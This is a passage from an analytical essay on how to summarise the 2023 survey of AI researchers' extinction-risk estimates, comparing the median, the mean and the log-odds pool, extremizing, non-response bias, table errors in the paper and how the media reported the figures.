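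Suppose that two people answer 1% and 25%. Their mean is 13% and their log-odds pool is 5.5%:

| Pool | Average D(answer, pool) | Average D(pool, answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 13% | 0.077 | 0.133 |
| Log-odds pool, 5.5% | 0.117 | 0.092 |

The middle column is the expected loss from reporting the pooled figure if one of the two people is right and we don't know which. The last column is the average loss the two people should expect if the pooled figure is right. Someone who answered 0% would then have an infinite expected loss unless the pool were also 0%.

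*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, a 2021 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, shows which pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking a respondent at random under a given scoring rule. For the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), it is the mean. For the logarithmic score, it is the log-odds pool.

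For the Brier score, the improvement equals the variance of the answers, whatever happens. The standard deviation for the 2023 general question was 23 points, so the improvement is 0.23², or 0.053. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Score if there is a catastrophe | Score if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Average respondent | 0.755 | 0.079 |
| Mean, 16.2% | 0.702 | 0.026 |
| Median, 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 |

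The median does better than the mean if there is no catastrophe, but worse than even the average respondent if there is one. So the mean is safer for someone who wants to beat the average respondent in either case, but that doesn't make its value of 16.2% more likely to be the true probability.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

An often-cited advantage of the log-odds pool is that it is externally Bayesian. Suppose everyone in a group learns the same new fact and agrees on how strongly it supports the event. They could update their own probabilities and then pool them, or pool first and then update the pooled probability. A pool is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same result.

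If the new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by four, the answers of the two people who said 1% and 25% become 3.9% and 57.1%.

| Pool | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.5% | 37.4% |
| Log-odds pool | 18.8% | 18.8% |

Multiplying everyone's odds by four adds ln 4 to each person's log-odds. The average log-odds also rises by ln 4, so the pooled answer is the same whether the update comes before or after pooling. Percentages don't all rise by the same amount, so their mean depends on the order.

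Christian Genest and James Zidek discussed this property at length in their 1986 review of ways to combine probability distributions. They also covered a competing property, that merging outcomes doesn't change the result, which the mean has and the log-odds pool lacks. No standard pool has both properties when there are three or more outcomes, so the choice depends on which matters more.

For a single yes-or-no event, external Bayesianity is a weaker argument for the log-odds pool than it seems, because the median has the property too. If everyone updates by the same likelihood ratio, their answers stay in the same order, so the same person's answer remains in the middle. The property fails only when the number of answers is even and the middle two differ, and then the discrepancy is small.

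The mean is inconsistent only if the two people's weights stay equal after the new evidence appears. The person who said 25% thought that evidence more likely than the person who said 1% did, so Bayes' rule raises the first person's weight from 50% to 63% and lowers the second's to 37%. With those weights, the mean of the updated answers is 37.4%, the same result as pooling first and then updating.

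The property assumes that people agree about the strength of the evidence, but AI researchers often disagree about it. The same experiment on a deceptive model might alarm one researcher and reassure another that such behaviour is easy to catch.

### Tests on resolved questions

The best-known test is in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, a 2014 paper by Ville Satopää and colleagues. They used forecasts on 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government.

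The model assumes that each person's log-odds are the correct log-odds, shrunk towards zero and with random noise added. Averaging the log-odds removes much of the noise, and multiplying the average by a number greater than one undoes the shrinkage. This method was more accurate than several common alternatives, including the ordinary mean. But the multiplication also pushes the result away from 50%, so the method's success isn't all due to averaging log-odds.

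Jaime Sevilla, a researcher on AI forecasting, relied partly on this paper in a 2021 forum post, *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds*. He also argued from external Bayesianity and from the way the mean ignores differences among very low answers. In a follow-up, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, he compared methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. These are the Brier scores, with and without extra weight for recent forecasts:

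| Method | Recent forecasts count more | All forecasts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool, pushed away from the base rate of 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 |
| Log-odds pool, pushed away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

The log-odds pool beat the median and the mean in both columns, which is evidence in its favour. The first row benefits somewhat from hindsight, because the share of questions that resolved positively was known only after they had resolved.

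The three basic methods scored similarly, though. When recent forecasts were given more weight, the mean scored 0.006 worse than the log-odds pool. That weighting improved every method's score by at least 0.013, so it mattered more than the choice of pool. It can't be applied to the survey, which has no later answers from the same people.

The difference can also be small on average but large on a particular kind of question. On many Metaculus questions the forecasts are close together, so all three methods give nearly the same figure, but on the general extinction question their results differ by a factor of three.

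A more relevant test would pick out resolved questions with a median forecast of about 5% and a mean of about 16%, and count how many of the events happened. About 5 in 100 would have happened if the medians were right, and about 16 in 100 if the means were right. One or two hundred unrelated questions should be enough to tell these apart. The events would still be ordinary ones, but the forecasts would show the same pattern of disagreement as the survey answers.

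### Extremizing a pool near 5%

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability further from some starting point. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which moves the result away from 50%.

The main reason to do this is that people often know different things. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each now says 75%, so any average of the two is also 75%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%, which is also the result of squaring the pooled odds of 3 to 1.

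If the two had found the same piece of evidence, 75% would be right and extremizing would be a mistake. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List build on this distinction to argue that geometric averaging suits a group whose members share the same information, while multiplying suits a group whose members each have their own. They think the mean can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth.

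Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave another reason in a 2014 paper. Near the ends of the scale, random error mostly pushes forecasts toward the middle, since someone who should say 98% can't overshoot by much but can easily say 80%. This makes an average of many forecasts too moderate.

Satopää and colleagues estimated powers between about 1.2 and 3.9. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden found that the right factor approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of forecasters grows, under certain assumptions about how their information overlaps. In their analysis, the pool should move away from the forecasters' shared prior, which is the probability they would all have given before learning anything specific and may be far from 50%.

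For a pool of 5%, the difference is enormous. The next table applies several factors to the log-odds, starting from a prior of 50% and from a prior of 1%:

| Factor | Result with a prior of 50% | Result with a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| 1.73 | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 21.5% |

If researchers started out undecided and their knowledge of AI brought them down to 5%, combining what they know should lower the figure further. But if they started out thinking the end of humanity was very unlikely, and arguments about AI raised their estimate to 5%, combining those arguments should raise it further.

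On Metaculus, the share of past questions that resolved positively is a reasonable prior. Extinction has no such record, and researchers would disagree about which prior to use.

The safest course is probably not to extremize, because researchers who publish at the same conferences have mostly read the same papers and heard the same arguments about AI risk. They disagree about how strong those arguments are, and extremizing doesn't resolve that disagreement. Anyone who extremizes the 5% anyway should say which prior they used, because the prior determines whether the figure goes up or down.

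### Arguments for the mean and the median

The log-odds pool was slightly more accurate in the tests above, but there are good reasons to hesitate before using it on these answers. The mean is the correct summary if each respondent has a different theory of how AI will turn out, exactly one theory is right, and all are equally likely to be right. The probability of a catastrophe is then the average of the probabilities under each theory.

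Disagreement about AI risk is at least partly like this. A researcher who says 80% and one who says 0.1% probably disagree on some basic question, such as whether very capable systems will resist correction. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is about 40%. The log-odds pool would give 6%, which is far too low in that case.

The mean also has some protection from overconfidence at the low end, because it hardly depends on whether people say 0.1% or 2%.

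The mean has no similar protection against high answers. It rises if some people answer 50% because they have no idea, or 90% because they are overconfident. Because most answers are 10% or below, random or careless answers are more likely to raise the mean than to lower it.

The median limits the effect of bad answers at both ends, as long as most respondents are sensible. It also did about as well as the mean on Metaculus, or slightly better. But a minority has little effect on it, however good their reasons are. That's a serious problem if the people who know most about a danger are few, but the survey offers no reliable way to identify them.

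### Why the test results may not carry over

The forecasters in the tests had practice and feedback. Good Judgment Project members received scores on their forecasts, and Metaculus users can see their own record and other people's forecasts. Someone who keeps saying 1% about things that then happen will learn to say it less often. Very low forecasts from these groups therefore carry some information, which the log-odds pool relies on.

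The survey's respondents are experts in AI, but Grace and colleagues don't know of any unusual forecasting skill among them. Grace and colleagues add that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly, and that when answers differ this widely, few can be close to the truth. They note that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works best when errors in opposite directions cancel out. If most researchers share a mistaken assumption, it will affect every pool.

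The median respondent took an estimated 16 minutes to finish the whole questionnaire, which also covered timelines, safety research and other topics, so few people can have spent more than a minute or two on the extinction question. By contrast, an election forecaster may follow a race for months and revise a forecast ten times.

Some forecasting projects try to make up for the lack of outcomes. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' estimates in the study by Karger and colleagues, used "reciprocal scoring" for long-run questions. It rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards agreement with a group that could be wrong. The survey offered no reward for accuracy.

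In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions and found little connection between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. So even within a single group, a good record on resolved questions didn't help identify whose extinction estimate to trust. Such a record also seems unlikely to identify the right way to combine those estimates.

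The other major difference concerns answers near 0%. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved positively, so a forecast close to zero was often wrong and scored badly. Very low answers are common on the survey, and the log-odds pool depends heavily on the floor applied to them. Accuracy tests on ordinary questions can't show which floor is right for extinction.

The tests give some reason to doubt the mean of 16.2%, since taking the mean was the least accurate method on Metaculus and usually gives answers that are too moderate. I would be surprised if the tests justified more than that.

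### Mean and median in the timeline answers

Grace and colleagues pooled the answers to the survey's timeline questions with the mean, and Adamczewski replaced it with the median in his 2024 reanalysis. He rated the effect of this change on the numbers as "high" and his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

He also merged the answers about automating all tasks (HLMI) with those about automating all occupations. These are the years in which each pooled forecast reaches a given probability:

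| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, tasks and occupations merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging accounts for part of the difference, but the median's effect is clearest in the last column. With the mean, a minority who thought full automation might never happen delayed the 80% date for occupations until 2843. The merged median forecast reaches 80% by 2103, earlier than either mean forecast.

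In all six of Adamczewski's plots, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median forecast is more confident, with its probability concentrated in fewer years. This could make it more accurate if the mean is too moderate, or less accurate if the respondents' disagreement reflects real uncertainty. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The median of such answers can fall between the clusters, or jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers.

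Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, not because he thought it more accurate. That reason makes sense for timelines but doesn't apply to the extinction questions, where each person gave one number and no dates. So the most detailed reanalysis of the survey doesn't support preferring the median of 5% as an estimate of the risk.

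### The survey's record so far

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 survey's median forecasts for 32 narrow milestones, such as writing simple Python code or folding laundry. Respondents had named the years by which each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. To allow for that year, he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023.

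He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, against about 9 that the forecasts implied. Counting the milestones in his table by the probability they had received gives:

| Median forecast | Milestones | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

This is quite good, although the groups are small and some of the judgements were close. Levermore's 90% range for the number achieved was 7 to 15.

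The Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Forecasts 1.5 times sooner would have scored 0.29, and forecasts 1.5 times later would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures). But giving every milestone the same 28% chance, which matches the 9 expected successes, would have scored about 0.22. The respondents were right about roughly how many milestones AI would reach, but the score is little evidence that they knew which ones.

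Levermore's method is partly responsible, because it rounds forecasts down. It counted one milestone's 40% forecast as 10%. He also compared the forecasts with a single random shuffle of them, which scored 0.31. But the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the respondents did have some sense of which milestones would come first.

He scored only the median, so his result doesn't show whether the mean would have been more accurate. He also warned that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

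A later forecast looks much less accurate. One milestone in the 2023 survey was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". The pooled forecast, a mean of the respondents' fitted curves, did not reach 50% until around 2050, 27 years after the survey.

On 20 November 2026, three years after the 2023 survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

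The proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's condition, because Alpöge took part in the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search away from an easier setting and towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof.

In addition to the Riemann hypothesis result, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If the model was given only the problem statement, AI met the condition in full within three years. The survey required only that a leading lab *could* do this within a year, so the milestone may have been feasible even earlier. AI at least came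 close to it more than twenty years before the date by which the pooled forecast gave it an even chance.

Other forecasters were surprised too. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050.

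One early success doesn't prove the survey's forecast was unreasonable. A forecast that reaches 50% after 27 years leaves some chance of success within three, and this milestone stands out among 39 because the result was so surprising. Levermore's full set of 32 is a fairer sample, though it covers only the first few years after 2016.

The case does illustrate a risk of using the median. If the answers about mathematics followed the pattern in Adamczewski's six plots, the median would have put the probability of an early solution even lower than the mean did, because the people who expected rapid progress were a minority and only the mean reflected how strongly they expected it.

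It's much harder to draw a lesson about extinction. The mathematics forecast was about when AI would be able to do something. An extinction forecast also depends on whether people build dangerous systems, whether those systems escape control and whether anyone can stop them. Faster progress could raise the risk by leaving less time to make AI safe, but researchers could give a date for mathematics that is twenty years too late and still be too worried about extinction, or not worried enough.

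## What each figure can fairly be said to represent

Nobody can check the extinction answers against events, so the choice between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% depends on what the figure is for. The median is the answer of a researcher in the middle of the group, and the mean is the average probability the whole group gives to extinction. Neither is necessarily the right probability to use in a decision, and both cover only the people who answered, about one in seven of those the survey team contacted.

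### Matching the summary to the purpose

For the general question in 2023, the options are:

| What someone wants to know | Summary to use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where a typical researcher stands | Median, with the quartiles | 5%, with inferred quartiles of 1% and 20% |
| How many researchers see a substantial risk | Share at or above a stated level | 47% answered 10% or more |
| How much of the group's total probability is on catastrophe | Mean | 16.2% |
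| What probability to use in a decision | Depends on why the answers differ | 5% to 16.2%, on the assumptions discussed below |

The median is the best single description of a typical researcher, but only a minority may have given an answer near it. On the five-outcome question, only about 20% of respondents gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%. The quartiles show how widely the answers varied. If the middle half ranged from 1% to 20%, "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" describes their views poorly.

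If each of the 1,321 respondents divided 100 points between catastrophe and no catastrophe according to their answer, they would put about 21,400 of the 132,100 points on catastrophe. The mean is that share, 16.2%. It would be the same if no respondent had answered 16.2%, with 214 certain of catastrophe and the other 1,107 ruling it out.

The log-odds pool is a reasonable estimate of the underlying probability under certain assumptions about respondents' errors. It does not describe a typical respondent or the group's total. Anyone who reports it should also state the floor used for answers of 0%.

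### Choosing a probability for a decision

If a catastrophe with probability p would cause a loss L, the expected loss is p × L, so it is 3.2 times as large at the mean of 16.2% as at the median of 5%. A safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk and costs 1% of L would prevent an expected loss of 1.62% of L at the mean, which is more than it costs, but only 0.5% of L at the median, which is less. The measure breaks even at a risk of 10%.

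*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. If the limit were 10%, the planner would accept a risk equal to the survey's median but not one equal to its mean. If it were 1%, the planner would reject both, so the choice between median and mean would make no difference.

The argument for the mean assumes that each of the 1,321 respondents has a different theory of AI and that all are equally likely to be right. The probability of a catastrophe is then the average of their answers. Using the median of 5% instead treats the people with high answers as less likely to be right than the others.

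The 1,321 researchers may be looking at much the same evidence, rather than holding different theories of AI, and making errors when they turn that evidence into a number. If so, each answer is a noisy estimate of the same probability. The mean removes the noise only if the errors, in percentage points, average out to zero. That is unlikely near the bottom of the scale, where someone who should say 5% can be up to 95 points too high but at most 5 points too low.

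Noise of this kind could produce the whole gap between the median and the mean. Suppose the evidence supports exactly 5%, and people's errors in log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.4, about the spread in the illustrative sample with a floor of 0.1%. Their answers would have a median of 5%, quartiles of about 1% and 21%, and a mean of about 16%. These figures almost exactly match the survey's, even though every departure from 5% in this example is an error.

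Carefully reasoned answers from people who disagree could have the same distribution as answers with random errors, so its shape can't distinguish disagreement from error. Asking the same people again would help, because random errors would change each time and settled opinions mostly wouldn't. In 2022 AI Impacts asked people who had taken part in 2016 the questions they had answered then, so its data may allow this test for the five-outcome question, though opinions can change a lot in six years.

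Someone who can't decide whether the differences between answers are noise, which gives 5%, or real disagreement, which gives 16.2%, can average the two figures. With even odds on each explanation, the result is 10.6%. The accuracy tests on resolved questions count slightly against the mean, but they are weak evidence here.

Decision-makers also shouldn't rely on the survey alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites two other estimates of AI's contribution to extinction risk this century: about 3 percentage points from Metaculus forecasters as of March 2026, and about 10 from the philosopher Toby Ord in 2020. AI Impacts recommends treating the survey's numbers as rough estimates, which often justify studying the risk urgently more than they justify acting on the exact values.

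### Whom the respondents represent

The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues consider this normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low response rate biases the results if the decision to take part depends on how worried people are, but not by itself.

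The team tried to prevent that in several ways, including payment, which gives people with no special interest in the topic a reason to take part. In 2023 it offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier surveys and listed some of the team's names and affiliations, so some recipients could have guessed more. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of affiliations and logos and saw no consistent effect on response rates, although this was not a careful experiment.

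Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Some of these differences are large, but they affect the results only if the groups also differ in opinion. People in industry and academia had the same median on the direct questions. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample.

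The comparison is limited because public records show where people work and how often others cite them, but not how much they worry about AI. Two researchers with similar careers may differ in how much they worry, and that difference may lead one to answer the survey and the other to ignore it.

### Criticism of the sample

Some researchers Scientific American interviewed about the 2023 survey had refused or ignored the invitation to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He felt many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and doubted that respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Because his refusal was connected to his views, it is the kind of non-response that could push the results up.

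Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't answer the survey because she doesn't usually respond when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also objected that the survey left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat to humanity. In the FAQ, Grace replies that funding for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

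The FAQ has little evidence about refusals like Dietterich's. In 2024 the team gave people who weren't taking part a link where they could explain why. Two of the 12 who replied mentioned consequences of such research that they wanted to prevent, such as "long-term" risks drawing attention away from other problems. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common such refusals are, but even if they were fairly common, their effect on the mean would be modest. If 10% of non-respondents would have answered 0% and the rest resembled the respondents, the mean for everyone contacted would be 14.8% instead of 16.2%.

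AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers may have been especially likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts uses as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers. The median answer among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so committed safety researchers can't be the reason the median is that high.

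This defence works much better for the median than for the mean. The FAQ doesn't give a mean for the people who had thought little about the subject. If that 10.3% answered 50% on average, which is only a guess, the mean for everyone else would be 12.3%.

Mitchell's suspicion about junior people is partly right, since highly cited researchers responded less often, but their opinions were similar. On the five-outcome question, 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations gave the worst outcome 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Experience seems to matter more. According to AI Impacts, the share giving 5% or more was 54% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. Since fewer than half of the most experienced group gave 5% or more, their median must be below 5%.

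Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. AI Impacts doubts that the extinction questions drove many of them away, because they could have seen extinction mentioned only on the third page, the last one anyone could reach without answering a question. In the worst case, if all 492 would have put 0% on "extremely bad", the share of people giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop below 5%.

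### If the people who did not answer were less worried

These checks can't rule out a larger bias. Suppose that the 85% who didn't answer in 2023 would have averaged 8.1% on the general question, half as much as the respondents. The mean for everyone contacted would be:

0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 8.1% = 2.4% + 6.9% = 9.3%

This is 6.9 points lower than the published mean, a difference more than ten times the standard error of 0.6 points. A larger sample with the same response rate would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

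The 8.1% assumed for non-respondents is probably too low. In a simple model with two kinds of researcher, worried ones average 50% and others average 5%. Respondents would then average 16.2% and non-respondents 8.1% only if about 39% of the worried researchers took the survey, compared with about 12% of the others. A threefold difference in response rates seems unlikely when the invitation didn't mention risk, but a smaller one is quite possible.

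We can't do the same calculation for the median, because an average of 8.1% doesn't show how many of the missing answers are above or below any particular value. Here are three ways for non-respondents to average 8.1%:

| Non-respondents' answers | Mean for everyone contacted | Median for everyone contacted |
|---|---|---|
| All say 8.1% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| 81% say 10% and 19% say 0% | 9.3% | 10% |
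| 10% say 81% and 90% say 0% | 9.3% | 0% |

None of these is realistic, but they show that the median could move in either direction while the mean falls to 9.3%. Calculating it would require assuming how all the missing answers are distributed.

A weaker conclusion is possible for the five-outcome question, on which 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If at least 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would still be 5% or more.

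### Differences between groups of respondents

Grace and colleagues report these medians for the direct questions:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | 10% |
| Studied in Europe | 5% |
| Studied in North America | 5% |
| Works in academia | 5% |
| Works in industry | 5% |
| Had thought more about the subject | 9% |
| Had thought less about the subject | 5% |

Medians tend to jump between round numbers, so the gap between 10% and 5% may reflect only a small difference in opinion, though its direction is still informative. People in Asia were less likely to respond, so a more representative sample would probably have given slightly higher answers.

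The paper's breakdown of the five-outcome question is less reliable. As mentioned earlier, one table in the appendix has 71% of the people who had thought more about the subject putting over 10% on an extremely bad outcome, which is incompatible with the median of 5% in another table. Two other pairs of figures in these tables conflict as well:

| Group | Outcome | Share answering more than 10% | Median | Can both be right? |
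|---|---|---|---|---|
| More thought | Extremely bad | 71% | 5% | No |
| Less thought | Extremely bad | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| More thought | Extremely good | 41% | 15% | No |
| Less thought | Extremely good | 68% | 10% | No |

The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the results for all respondents. The two groups had 1,113 and 621 members, so if 71% and 34% of them answered more than 10%, that would be about 1,000 people. But only about 1,025 of all 2,704 respondents answered 10% or more. That would leave about 25 answers of 10% or more among the other 970 people, most of whom had presumably thought about the subject "a moderate amount". It isn't believable that this group was so much less worried than the other two.

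Swapping the labels of the two groups in the first table would fix both conflicts about extremely good outcomes, but not the problem with the 71%. That figure would then apply to the people who had thought less, whose median is also 5%. The journal's page for the article by Grace and colleagues showed no correction in May 2026.

The error matters because the paper uses these results to answer the objection that college graduates in another study gave far lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues reply that researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher answers. The medians of 9% and 5% on the direct questions still support that reply, but the 71% shouldn't count as evidence for it until someone recalculates it from the released data.

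### How others have reported the figures

AI Impacts' January 2024 press release led with the median of 5% and also gave the mean of 16%. Several news articles reported only the 5%, and some described it wrongly.

Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called 5% the "mean prediction" for both the general question and the 100-year question. The actual means were 16.2% and 14.4%. A mean of 5% on the general question would barely be possible. The 47% of respondents who answered 10% or more add at least 4.7 points to the mean, so nearly everyone else would have had to answer 0%.

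IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the median of 5% the "average estimate". That is defensible, since a median is a kind of average, but most readers will take "average" to be the mean.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described the result as a 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. This description combines the general question's median with the wording of the loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10%, and leaves out disempowerment.

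It is also easy to confuse "5%" with "5% or more". FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) has an accurate headline, but the article reports that almost 58% of respondents gave a 5% chance. That 58% includes everyone who gave a higher answer, even 50% or 90%. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) correctly reports that a majority put the risk at 5% or greater.

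Later papers quote different figures from the same survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives only the mean of 14.4% and calls it "extinction risk within 100 years", citing Wikipedia among its sources. The number and the time frame are correct, but the paper omits the median and the word "disempowerment". It also lists estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%, but these come from well-known individuals such as Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, not from the survey, so they don't show how widely its respondents disagreed.

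Some papers instead report the share of respondents who answered at least 10%, which avoids the choice between mean and median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and correctly adds that respondents had to assume that AI will outperform humans at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the share at 37.8% to 51.4%. This is also accurate, though readers may not realise that the range comes from four different questions.

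*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the most complete report, with the wording of the general question, the number of answers, the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2%. It compares these with a median of about 50% and a mean of 50.5% among 89 people at a Harvard book talk, surveyed before it began. It explains that the comparison is loose because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and were asked to assume that AI companies face little outside interference.

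### A fair way to state the result

A writer could take 5% or 19.4% from the 2023 survey, and either would be a correct figure for one of its questions. A fair report should therefore name the question and give both the median and the mean. It should keep the word "disempowerment", because the direct questions cover more than extinction, and mention the response rate. For the general question, it could read:

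In October 2023, 1,321 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and 47% answered 10% or more. The survey's response rate was 15%.
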